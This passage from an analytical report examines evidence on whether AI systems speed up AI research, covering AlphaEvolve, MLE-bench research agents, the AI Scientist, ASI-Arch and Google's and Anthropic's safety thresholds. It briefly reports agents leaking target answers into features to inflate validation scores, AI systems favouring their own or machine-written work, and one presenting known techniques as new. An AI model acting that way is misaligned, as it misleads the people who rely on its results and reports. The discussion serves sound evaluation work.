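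The search does not change Gemini's weights either, so the model is no better at writing kernels afterwards. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with methods that adjust a model's weights while it works on a problem. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve produces, which would be a more direct form of self-improvement. Google executives Kohli and Vahdat already use the phrase "self-improving algorithms" in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*. That is misleading, because the packing rule in the example above is improved by Gemini and cannot improve itself.

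Still, small savings could matter if each one led to another. Suppose the first round speeds up training by g, and each round's gain is r times the previous one. If r is less than 1, the gains add up to

g + gr + gr² + gr³ + … = g / (1 − r)

For a first gain of 1%, the totals are as follows.

| Each gain as a share of the previous one (r) | Sum of all the gains |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2% |
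| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |
| 100% | No limit |

Compounding makes little difference to these sums except when r is 99%, where training would end up about 2.7 times as fast. The total stays small unless r is very close to 100%.

If cheaper computing is the only link between rounds, r should be low. A 1% saving lets Google run about 1% more searches. If discoveries increase in proportion, and an ordinary round of searching gains 1%, the extra searches add 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. That makes r about 0.01, so almost all of the benefit comes from the first round. A much higher r would require each saving to make the next Gemini noticeably better at finding savings.

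Google may well find another 1% next year, but this would not show that r is 1, since a fixed improver could produce equal savings from one kernel after another. Progress would also be slow. Novikov and colleagues say that the feedback takes months and that "the gains are moderate". At 1% a round and two rounds a year, doubling the speed of training would take 70 rounds, or 35 years.

Researchers could measure the part of the loop that runs through the model by running AlphaEvolve with an older Gemini and then with a newer one. The ablation with a small model suggests that the newer Gemini would do better. However, people are responsible for most of the difference between one Gemini and the next, so researchers would also have to work out how much of the newer model's advantage came from AlphaEvolve's savings. With a saving of 1%, that share would probably be too small to detect.

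### What people have to supply

AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the candidates, which Novikov and colleagues call its main limitation. The score also has to distinguish slightly better candidates from slightly worse ones, so that the search can improve them step by step. Running time is ideal for this, which helps explain why so many of the results at Google concern speed. It is far harder to score whether a new training idea will make a much larger model better at reasoning.

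Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that code is correct, can extend the method to programs where tests alone are not enough, though someone still has to specify what the program should do. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes a later Google DeepMind project of this kind.

Setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve can take longer than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and goals would lead it to valid solutions. The mathematics paper *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) warns that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever the scoring code measures, so the meaning of a result depends on the chosen tests and penalties. Google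 now sells AlphaEvolve to businesses, but customers must still supply working code and their own measures of success, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

Outsiders also can't check the production figures, because they depend on Google's private code, chips and workloads. Google's white paper says that AlphaEvolve reduced the work of tuning a kernel from months to days, while its launch announcement says from weeks to days. Both report the same speedup, but the saving in engineers' time looks like a rough estimate.

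### Simple baselines

AlphaEvolve's code is private, so other researchers have built their own versions. The best known are OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, the second from the Japanese company Sakana AI. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system. Its developers compared it with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve using matched budgets, but for AlphaEvolve they had only Google's published results.

These systems have many parts, and a much simpler program might do as well. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two such programs in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. The first sends the same prompt to a model up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second generates 20 programs, puts three random working ones into the prompt for the next 20, and repeats this for ten generations before starting again. Neither deliberately builds on the programs with the best scores. The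 researchers ran both baselines and ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The table shows four of the nine problems.

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
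| Uncertainty inequality, a bound from analysis (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

On the nine problems, repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sampling in generations did so on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so its exact rank is uncertain, but its extra complexity clearly didn't help much. OpenEvolve crashed on three problems and did poorly on the other six, although it used different models.

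The case against AlphaEvolve itself is weaker. Sampling in generations matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems. Those were the only four on which it beat the earlier records, whereas AlphaEvolve had beaten all nine. On the kissing number, the baselines and ShinkaEvolve fell far short of the old record of 592. However, AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so these figures don't show how much of its lead comes from evolution.

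An ablation by AlphaEvolve's developers found that evolution helped, but only on two tasks, one of which was the kissing number. Later evidence points the other way. Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Tsoukalas and colleagues, including several of AlphaEvolve's developers, which found that a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

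How people set up the problem can matter more than the choice of search. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the other methods found the same value. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best circle packing in all three runs with hints and in one of three without them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, who studied AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), had likewise noted that a good formulation could decide whether it beat a record or got stuck.

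Gideoni and colleagues found a different problem when they used code evolution to design agent scaffolds, as in ADAS. The search scored each candidate scaffold on competition mathematics questions and kept the best one. The winners from every automated method scored more than ten points lower on a new set of questions, worse than a plain majority vote among the model's answers. Much of their apparent advantage had been luck in the original scoring. Retesting the most promising scaffolds before choosing one fixed this, and repeated sampling then found a scaffold about as good as a vote among ten answers.

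These comparisons are evidence about the size of r. If much of the gain comes from how people formulate and score a problem, a better search program will not speed up the loop much. A better Gemini might, but only if it could also decide what to search for and how to score it.

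## Agents that carry out machine-learning research, from 2024

AlphaEvolve needs someone to give it a working program and a way to score changes. A research agent starts with only a dataset or a research question, then decides what to try, writes and runs the experiments, and reports a result. People still do most of this work between one model and the next, so agents that did it well could speed up a feedback loop like Google's far more than a faster kernel does.

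In one typical test task, an agent must work out whether Edgar Allan Poe, H. P. Lovecraft or Mary Shelley wrote a given sentence. The agent gets thousands of sentences labelled with their authors, and others without labels. It sets aside some of the labelled sentences, trains a model on the rest, and tests the model on the ones it set aside, which gives a development score. It changes the code and tries again until time runs out, then submits predictions for the unlabelled sentences. These are scored against the hidden labels as a held-out test.

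### MLE-bench and its medals

Kaggle is a website that hosts competitions to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into *MLE-bench*, a benchmark for agents. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, not counting training time, and would need more than ten hours for 15. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private, so for many competitions they made a new test set from part of the public training data.

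A program scores the agent's predictions and finds where that score would have ranked among the human entries. The rank needed for a medal depends on the number of teams. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% in a competition with 1,000 teams or more, and in the top 40% in one with fewer than 250. The main result is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

Agents had 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition. The best combination was OpenAI's o1-preview model in AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle that keeps a tree of candidate programs and repeatedly improves one of them. It won medals in 16.9% of attempts, and in 34.1% of competitions with eight attempts at each. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts in AIDE, but in only 0.8% and 4.4% in two general-purpose scaffolds, which sometimes stopped within minutes.

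A medal shows that an agent can build a competitive predictive model from start to finish without help. This is hard across so many subjects, and only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. But in each competition, people have already chosen the question, collected the data and decided how to measure success. *FML-bench* (2025), a rival benchmark, argues that MLE-bench's emphasis on data pipelines and submission formats may distract from understanding machine learning.

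The human scores also date from when each competition ran, which was 2013 for one bird-recognition task. An agent can use pre-trained models that the human competitors did not have. Its training data may also include the winning solutions. Chan and colleagues disqualify code that closely resembles popular public solutions, but this check cannot detect a model that has only learned which technique won. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* describes such contamination as likely and introduces a benchmark of 25 competitions that are still running.

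Some of MLE-bench's tasks are faulty too. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) repaired four of the 30 tasks they used in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. In three of the four, the files given to the agent contained the test answers or data that revealed them. The benchmark's maintainers knew about the faults but had left them in place so that old and new scores would stay comparable.

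Winning medals also falls short of self-improvement, because a model that recognises birds cannot improve the agent that built it. Microsoft has moved closer with FT-Dojo, in which agents fine-tune language models.

### Microsoft's R&D-Agent

*R&D-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's system for MLE-bench, in which one agent proposes ideas and another implements them. This division is modelled on how human data scientists work. The system works in rounds of four steps.

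1. The research agent reviews earlier programs and the time left. Early on it favours new and cheap ideas, and later it can use expensive methods such as combining many models.
2. It identifies the main weakness of the current program and suggests several remedies. A model judge picks one, because ideas cost much less to write than to test.
3. The development agent writes the code and debugs it on a small sample of the data.
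4. Once the code works, the system runs it on the full data and scores it on validation data that was fixed at the start.

In the task about horror writers, the research agent might propose counting semicolons because the current model doesn't use punctuation. Several branches run in parallel from deliberately different starting ideas and share their best findings. Before submitting anything, the system retests the leading programs from all the branches on the same data.

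R&D-Agent won medals in 35.1% of attempts across all 75 tasks, using GPT-5, one V100 (an older graphics processor) and 12 hours per competition. The rate was 29.7% with OpenAI's o3 for the ideas and GPT-4.1 for the code. Yang and colleagues then replaced one component at a time with a simpler version.

| Component simplified | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.1% |
| Shared memory between branches | 32.0% |
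| Consistent retesting of the best programs | 30.7% |
| Planning around the time left | 26.7% |
| Detailed reasoning about what to try | 26.7% |
| Parallel branches | 25.3% |
| Debugging on a sample of the data | 24.0% |

The researchers ran each simplified version only once, so the versions' exact ranking means little, but the larger drops are far outside the spread of the full system's three runs. To save computing power, they tested these versions on 40 tasks where R&D-Agent or one of two rivals had already won medals, and counted the other 35 as failures. This slightly favours the full system, because a simplified version got no credit for any medal it might have won on those 35 tasks.

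The comparison with a rival, ML-Master, is harder to interpret. ML-Master had scored 29.3% with DeepSeek-R1 and a faster processor, but it scored 16.9% when Microsoft ran it with GPT-5 on a V100. Yang and colleagues conclude that the design of their framework, and not just the choice of model, explains R&D-Agent's lead. The design probably explains part of it, but ML-Master lost 12.4 points when its model and hardware changed, more than twice R&D-Agent's lead over ML-Master's published score. One possible reason for the drop is that a scaffold developed around one model can suit another badly.

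### Google's MLE-STAR

*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), from Google Cloud, describes an agent that looks up better models on the web and then works on one part of the code at a time. This approach is meant to correct two weaknesses of earlier agents, which tended to choose familiar but outdated models, such as a 2015 network for recognising images, and rewrote the whole program at every step.

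The agent first retrieves four suitable models with example code. It writes and scores a program for each, then merges the others into the best one for as long as the score keeps rising. Next it runs an ablation study to find the part of the program that matters most. It tries several ways of rewriting that part and keeps the best version if the score improves. After four such rounds, each starting with a new ablation study, it looks for a good way to combine two separately developed programs.

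An ablation is a sensible but imperfect guide, because the most important part of a program does not always have the most room for improvement. For example, removing the text model from the horror-writer program would ruin its score even if no better text model existed. MLE-STAR partly deals with this by showing the agent which parts it has already refined, so that it moves on to others.

Another check looks for code that uses information it should not have. Nam and colleagues report that in one competition, without this check, refinement raised validation accuracy from 81.9% to 86.8%, while test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. The agent had built some of the model's inputs from the answers the model was supposed to predict.

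Nam and colleagues tested MLE-STAR on only the 22 easiest tasks in MLE-bench. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and up to 24 hours per task, it won medals in 43.9% of attempts, compared with 25.8% for AIDE using the same model. They also describe a rise from 25.8% to 63.6%, but the higher figure comes from MLE-STAR with the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fair estimate of the design's contribution is therefore 18.1 percentage points. Little of this gain came from the elaborate search for ways to combine programs, since averaging their predictions also won medals in 43.9% of attempts, although fewer were gold.

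### Whether strong models still need this machinery

Microsoft and Google added more structure around the model. In 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL examined how much of that structure still helped. They gave every system the same model, processor and time limit, and added common components one by one.

The largest gain came from letting the model work directly on a computer. In a chat set-up, the model receives a summary of the data, returns a complete program as text, and tries again if it gets an error message. In a coding-agent set-up, it can open the files, run commands and fix problems as it finds them. Two strong Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, performed much better as coding agents.

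Once the model could do this, more elaborate search added little. The researchers compared four strategies for choosing what to work on next: continue from the latest program, continue from the best so far, pick one using a formula that balances good scores against neglected options, or start afresh. No strategy was significantly better than another. Malena, their system that runs the model in a single 24-hour session, won more medals than any of the four. The program around the model does little more than prompt it to continue and report the time left whenever it stops early.

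Extra agents did not help Malena on 14 tasks of intermediate difficulty. One session won medals in 55.7% of runs, three independent sessions sharing a processor won them in 52.4%, and three that could also send each other messages won them in 33.3%.

Brilliantov and colleagues then compared Malena with four published systems on 30 MLE-bench tasks. The table gives the medal rates after 24 hours on one A100 processor.

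| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

The results are evidence that a strong model no longer needs an elaborate scaffold to score well, but weaker evidence that scaffolds become steadily less useful as models improve. Malena beat every rival with GLM 5.2 but only tied with Arbor on medals with Kimi K3. With Gemma, the weakest model, MLEvolve's submissions outranked significantly more human entries than Malena's did, although the difference in medals could be due to chance.

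This conflicts with Microsoft's ablations less than it seems to. Malena tended to refine one general program, and towards the end of a run it concentrated on combining models and other ways of raising the score. R&D-Agent's rules enforced a similar schedule. A model that can run its own code can also test it on a small sample first without a separate procedure. These practices may matter as much as ever, but a stronger model already follows them. The study did not include R&D-Agent or MLE-STAR, so it cannot show how either would perform with a 2026 model.

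Malena still relies on some design choices. Its medal rate on 29 tasks fell from 59.4% to 50.6% when the researchers removed its tools for background jobs and its tool for checking the time and hardware. Removing only the background-job tools did not lower the rate, which suggests that the agent needs help keeping track of time. The researchers also fixed bugs in the rival systems and tried alternative settings for some of them, but they acknowledge that they may still have tuned Malena more.

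With GLM 5.2, a run of Malena used about $12 of model calls, compared with $2 for AiScientist. Malena is simple, but its single long session resends a growing history to the model at every turn, which adds to the cost. The difference in cost matters less in practice because renting the processor for a day costs between $24 and $85.

### Comparing the scores

*Pro² Agent* (2026), which uses separate agents to direct, implement and review the work, has the highest MLE-bench score among these systems. It won medals in 70.7% of the 75 tasks with 24 hours per task and in 76.0% with 48 hours, each in a single run. Nobody has reported what one plain session would score with the same models and time, so these results do not refute the Apple study.

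| System | Model | Tasks | Time and processor | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | All 75 | 24 hours, A10 | 16.9% |
| R&D-Agent (2025) | GPT-5 | All 75 | 12 hours, V100 | 35.1% |
| MLE-STAR (2025) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 easiest | 24 hours | 43.9% |
| MLE-STAR (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 easiest | 24 hours | 63.6% |
| Malena (2026) | GLM 5.2 | 30, mostly of medium difficulty | 24 hours, A100 | 62.5% |
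| Pro² Agent (2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | All 75 | 24 hours, A100 | 70.7% |

Medal rates have risen a great deal in two years, but the table can't be used to rank the designs. The choice of tasks alone can more than double a score. For example, AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts on the full benchmark and 36.6% on the 22 easiest tasks. MLE-STAR's 63.6% may therefore be no better than R&D-Agent's 35.1%. MLE-STAR could also search the web, and Malena's tasks included the four repaired ones. *MARS* (2026), co-written by several of MLE-STAR's developers, sensibly lists official leaderboard scores separately from those measured in one shared environment.

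### The AI Scientist and its reviewers

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI, working with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia, released a system that also decides what is worth studying, a decision Kaggle agents never have to make. Lu and colleagues describe it in *The AI Scientist* (2024). A person supplies a small working experiment, such as code that trains a tiny language model. The system proposes changes to it, searches the literature to see whether the ideas are new, edits the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper, all for less than $15. *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (2026) describes it as an early system that automated the whole process from idea to paper "within constrained templates".

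An AI model reviewed the first machine-written papers. Lu and colleagues had tested this reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR, where its decisions to accept or reject were about as accurate as those of human reviewers. But human-written papers are not a good test of how it handles machine-written ones. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine experiments, an AI reviewer favoured machine-written papers.

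In a less favourable outside evaluation, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system and found that coding errors ruined about 42% of its experiments. They also found that the system described some well-known techniques as new.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the second version of the system, uses tree search and does not need a human-written template. Sakana's team picked three of the system's papers and, with the organisers' agreement, submitted them to an ICLR workshop on negative results. The human reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported that a method for helping networks combine familiar elements in new ways had not worked, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. These were enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew the paper as planned.

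This fair, blind review of one paper shows that such a system can sometimes write something reviewers consider worth discussing. However, people had chosen which papers to submit, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference. Sakana's own researchers concluded that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

### ASI-Arch and the count of discoveries

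A group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University applied research agents to the design of language models, a problem much closer to self-improvement. In ordinary attention, the model compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so the work only doubles, but the model may lose details. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) built a system called ASI-Arch to look for better forms of linear attention.

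ASI-Arch starts from DeltaNet, a human design. One agent proposes a change and writes the code, another trains the resulting model and fixes errors, and a third analyses the results for the next round. Each design's score combines the model's prediction error, its benchmark results and a rating from a model used as a judge. The system first tested designs in models with about 20 million weights, then tested the promising ones at about 340 million. It ran 1,773 experiments, used 20,000 hours of processor time and produced 106 designs that the researchers called state of the art.

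They also plotted the number of successful designs against computing time, found a nearly straight line, and called this the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery. The name is misleading. If each experiment has the same chance p of success, the expected number of successes after n experiments is

p × n

which is a straight line for any search, including a random one. With 106 successes in 1,773 experiments, p is about 6%. A scaling law for language models describes how much better a model gets with more computing power. A count of designs that pass a fixed threshold says nothing about whether later designs are better than earlier ones, and many of the 106 could be variations on the same idea.

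ASI-Arch's best designs beat strong human ones by only about a percentage point on average, in models hundreds of times smaller than commercial systems. Such small advantages often disappear in larger models. It would also help to compare the designs with random changes to DeltaNet found using the same computing time, since neural architecture search looked less impressive after that kind of comparison. ASI-Arch's agents ran on existing language models throughout, so the designs they found did not improve the agents themselves.

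### Testing research ideas by running them

In a 2024 Stanford study, experts rated a language model's research proposals as more novel than those of human researchers. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well such ideas work in practice. In this follow-up study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and writing a short paper about it. When other experts reviewed the finished projects, scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. A judge that only reads proposals will therefore overrate those written by models.

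In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated the testing of research ideas. One model proposes ideas, an agent writes the code for each, and a cluster of processors runs the experiments in parallel. They tried using this system to improve a small language model's mathematical reasoning, starting from the training algorithm GRPO, and to train a small language model to a given accuracy as quickly as possible.

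The results depended heavily on how the system learned from the experiments. Within ten rounds, evolutionary search raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4% and cut the training time for the other task from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. But the search often stopped making progress early. People competing publicly on nearly the same task had cut the training time to under three minutes, after more than a year of building on one another's ideas.

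Using reinforcement learning to train the model that proposed the ideas was less successful. Its average idea improved, but its best ideas did not, because it settled on simple changes that reliably worked. Reinforcement learning had similarly narrowed the range of solutions in mathematics. This is a more serious drawback in research, where one excellent idea is usually worth more than many mediocre ones.

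These experiments also come close to testing an improver. The trained model proposed better changes on average, which would help a self-improvement loop in a routine step that takes little compute, but a loop that keeps only the best result of each round would have gained almost nothing from the training.

### Research ability in late 2026

By October 2026, the best models could outdo experts at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), who had both worked on MLE-bench, tested this in "TasteVal" with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. The study also recruited 24 experts, and Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December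 2025.

For "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

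The two results are compatible, partly because the evaluations use different standards. TasteVal compares how much computing power people and models need. Epoch judges whether finished work is good enough to use, and one serious flaw can make it unusable. A model could plan efficient experiments and still write a report that buries the most important result. Although no task met Epoch's full standard, much of the work was sound. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's grading and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

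Choosing experiments also takes a different kind of judgment from choosing which findings to report. An agent soon learns whether its last experiment helped and can adjust, but it gets no similar feedback on which of ten findings a reader most needs to know. Anthropic has tested a related skill with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, where the model predicts which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model it tested, scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, 60% is not clearly better than chance. The result is consistent with the idea that models are much better at research when they can learn from experiments than when they have to judge importance in advance, although Fable 5 is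 older than the models in Epoch's title and the subject is narrow.

Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. People can correct for this when they review an agent's report. An agent that decided for itself which research to build on would be more likely to keep its own weaker work, and more computing power would not fix that.

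## Whether AI is speeding up the companies' own research

A benchmark like TasteVal measures how well a model does a chosen set of research tasks. A company's rate of progress also depends on many other things, including how long its training runs take, how many chips it owns and how quickly its staff can agree on what to build. A model could therefore do very well on research benchmarks without the company that uses it improving its products any faster.

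In its October 2026 safety report for the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its own research from AI. But in November its chief told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in Gemini's recent gains.

### Google's thresholds and its finding

Google introduced its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for severe risks from powerful models, in May 2024. By the third version, in September 2025, machine-learning research was one of the framework's four main areas of risk, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

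The 2025 framework has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at a comparable cost. Because the acceleration level is defined by the pace of progress, models that only assist Google's researchers could reach it if they sped up progress enough.

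In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google assesses research automation as part of the risk of losing control of AI. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" refers to the whole process that produces a better model, not to any one step. It also finds that some components of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved. Under the 2025 wording, the lack of significant end-to-end acceleration would put Gemini below the acceleration level.

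Automation of individual parts of the work has gone quite far. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the Argon report. AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Around 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

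None of these figures measures speed. If a team writes 1,000 lines of code a week and an agent adds 3,000 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 75% of the team's code, but the team still takes just as long to write its own 1,000 lines. The extra tests may be useful, but the percentage doesn't measure how useful they are.

The share of AI-assisted changes rose from 44% to 91% within five months. If that share tracked the pace of research, Google should have seen its research speed up. Either the share is a poor guide to pace, or its effects take longer than a few months to appear. The share can rise by only nine more points, so it will soon stop being useful as a measure. The 88% figure has more room to change. If it fell to 20%, people would be leaving most changes to the agents, which would at least free a lot of their time.

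### Amdahl's law

Even when AI does save time on coding, the effect on the whole project can be small. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If a part takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − p) + p / s )

In a hypothetical 100-day research project, coding takes 30 days, and choosing ideas, waiting for training runs, interpreting the results and persuading colleagues take the other 70. If coding becomes five times faster, it takes 6 days and the whole project takes 76, making it about 1.3 times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would still take 70 days, making it 1.43 times as fast.

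The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases. The shares are illustrative, because Google's real one isn't public.

| Coding's share of the time | Coding twice as fast | Coding five times as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5.00 |

The value of s has to account for the time people spend instructing the agent and checking its work. An engineer who used to spend 60 minutes on a change, 20 of them typing, might now save 15 minutes of typing but spend 10 more on review. The AI would have written three quarters of the code, but the change would still take 55 minutes, so s would be about 1.1. At Google, 88% of changes need repeated human input, so review time could easily be large.

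The returns from faster coding also diminish quickly. Once coding is down to 6 days out of 76, making it twice as fast again saves only 3 days. After that, a better coding agent saves little more time unless it can also do some of the other work.

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers do the same project, only faster. In practice, because AI makes code easier to write, they may try ideas they would once have skipped. Running ten experiments instead of two could find a better idea in the same number of days, and Amdahl's formula wouldn't count that gain. This is probably the best argument that the formula understates the value of AI-written code. But the extra experiments need chips, and a lab whose chips are already busy can't run them even if the code is ready. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research,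 although he thinks better algorithms have contributed more than larger training runs to recent progress.

### The part that agents do badly

How much the rest of the work limits progress depends on whether AI can do it too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI called InnovationEval, in which AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes, so it belongs to the same family as Apple's RLTL;DR. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of processor time for experiments, and their best efforts achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

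This figure is low, and it concerns the stage that, by Amdahl's law, would become the bottleneck once coding is fast. But a published technique is a high standard. Researchers try many ideas and write papers about the ones that work, so most human researchers with the same budget and a single attempt would probably fall well short of SDPO too. Epoch has so far used only one human innovation, and an agent that did badly on this one might do better on another. The result is also consistent with TasteVal, where Claude Opus 5.5 got more than experts did out of each unit of computing power, because running an efficient series of experiments is a different skill from having an idea worth a paper.

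In Google's case, the result makes the October finding easier to believe. If agents write most of the code but seldom invent a good method, people would still have to supply the new methods, and research would move at close to the pace people can manage.

### Kavukcuoglu's statement

Koray Kavukcuoglu has led Google DeepMind since August 2026. According to The News International's summary of his 29 November interview with the *Financial Times*, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that he also credited it with the faster launch schedule but did not claim that the process runs by itself. He also said that Google would keep people in charge of it.

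His statement and the October finding can both be true, mainly because he was using the term loosely. In these accounts it covers AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug the next model, which is self-improvement with people involved. Everyone agrees that this happens at Google, and the Argon report's second finding is much the same. It would be recursive in the stricter sense only if each Gemini were better than the last at improving Gemini, and neither the interview nor the report's two findings show this. The best documented example of Gemini contributing to its own training is still AlphaEvolve's kernel, which cut training time by 1%.

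The two statements also make different comparisons. To find acceleration, Google has to compare the present pace with the past. To call AI a major factor, Kavukcuoglu needs only to compare the present pace with what it would have been without AI. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. If Google's pace would otherwise have dropped to 80% of its earlier level, and AI made the work 1.25 times as productive, the pace would be the same as before:

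0.8 × 1.25 = 1

In that case, AI would be a major factor in progress even though progress had not sped up. It is hard to say whether anything like this happened, because nobody can observe how Google would have progressed without AI.

Google released its four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so the interview came after the release of models that the Argon report did not cover. But a few weeks is a short time for AI's contribution to go from insignificant to major. More plausibly, the effects of coding agents from the spring and summer were only starting to appear in finished models by the autumn. If so, the next safety report should show some acceleration.

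The claim about the launch schedule is harder to reconcile with the October finding. Releasing four models in five weeks is faster than before, but it is weak evidence of faster research. In *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, a Taiwanese news report on the interview, 羅 (2026) explains that Carbon is for hard problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks, and Neon falls between the two. One round of research can produce several such variants. Alphabet, Google's parent, also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which would speed up releases even if AI did none of the research.

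Both statements are Google's assessments of its own work, made under opposite incentives. A chief executive talking to a newspaper benefits if his company appears to be ahead in the most talked-about part of the field. A company writing a safety report has a reason not to find that it has crossed its own threshold, because crossing one brings new obligations. The October finding deserves more weight because it answers a defined question about the whole research process.

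### A doubling at Anthropic

Outsiders have looked more closely at Anthropic. Its safety policy has a threshold much like Google's, but Anthropic's includes a number (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and if AI, rather than more computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

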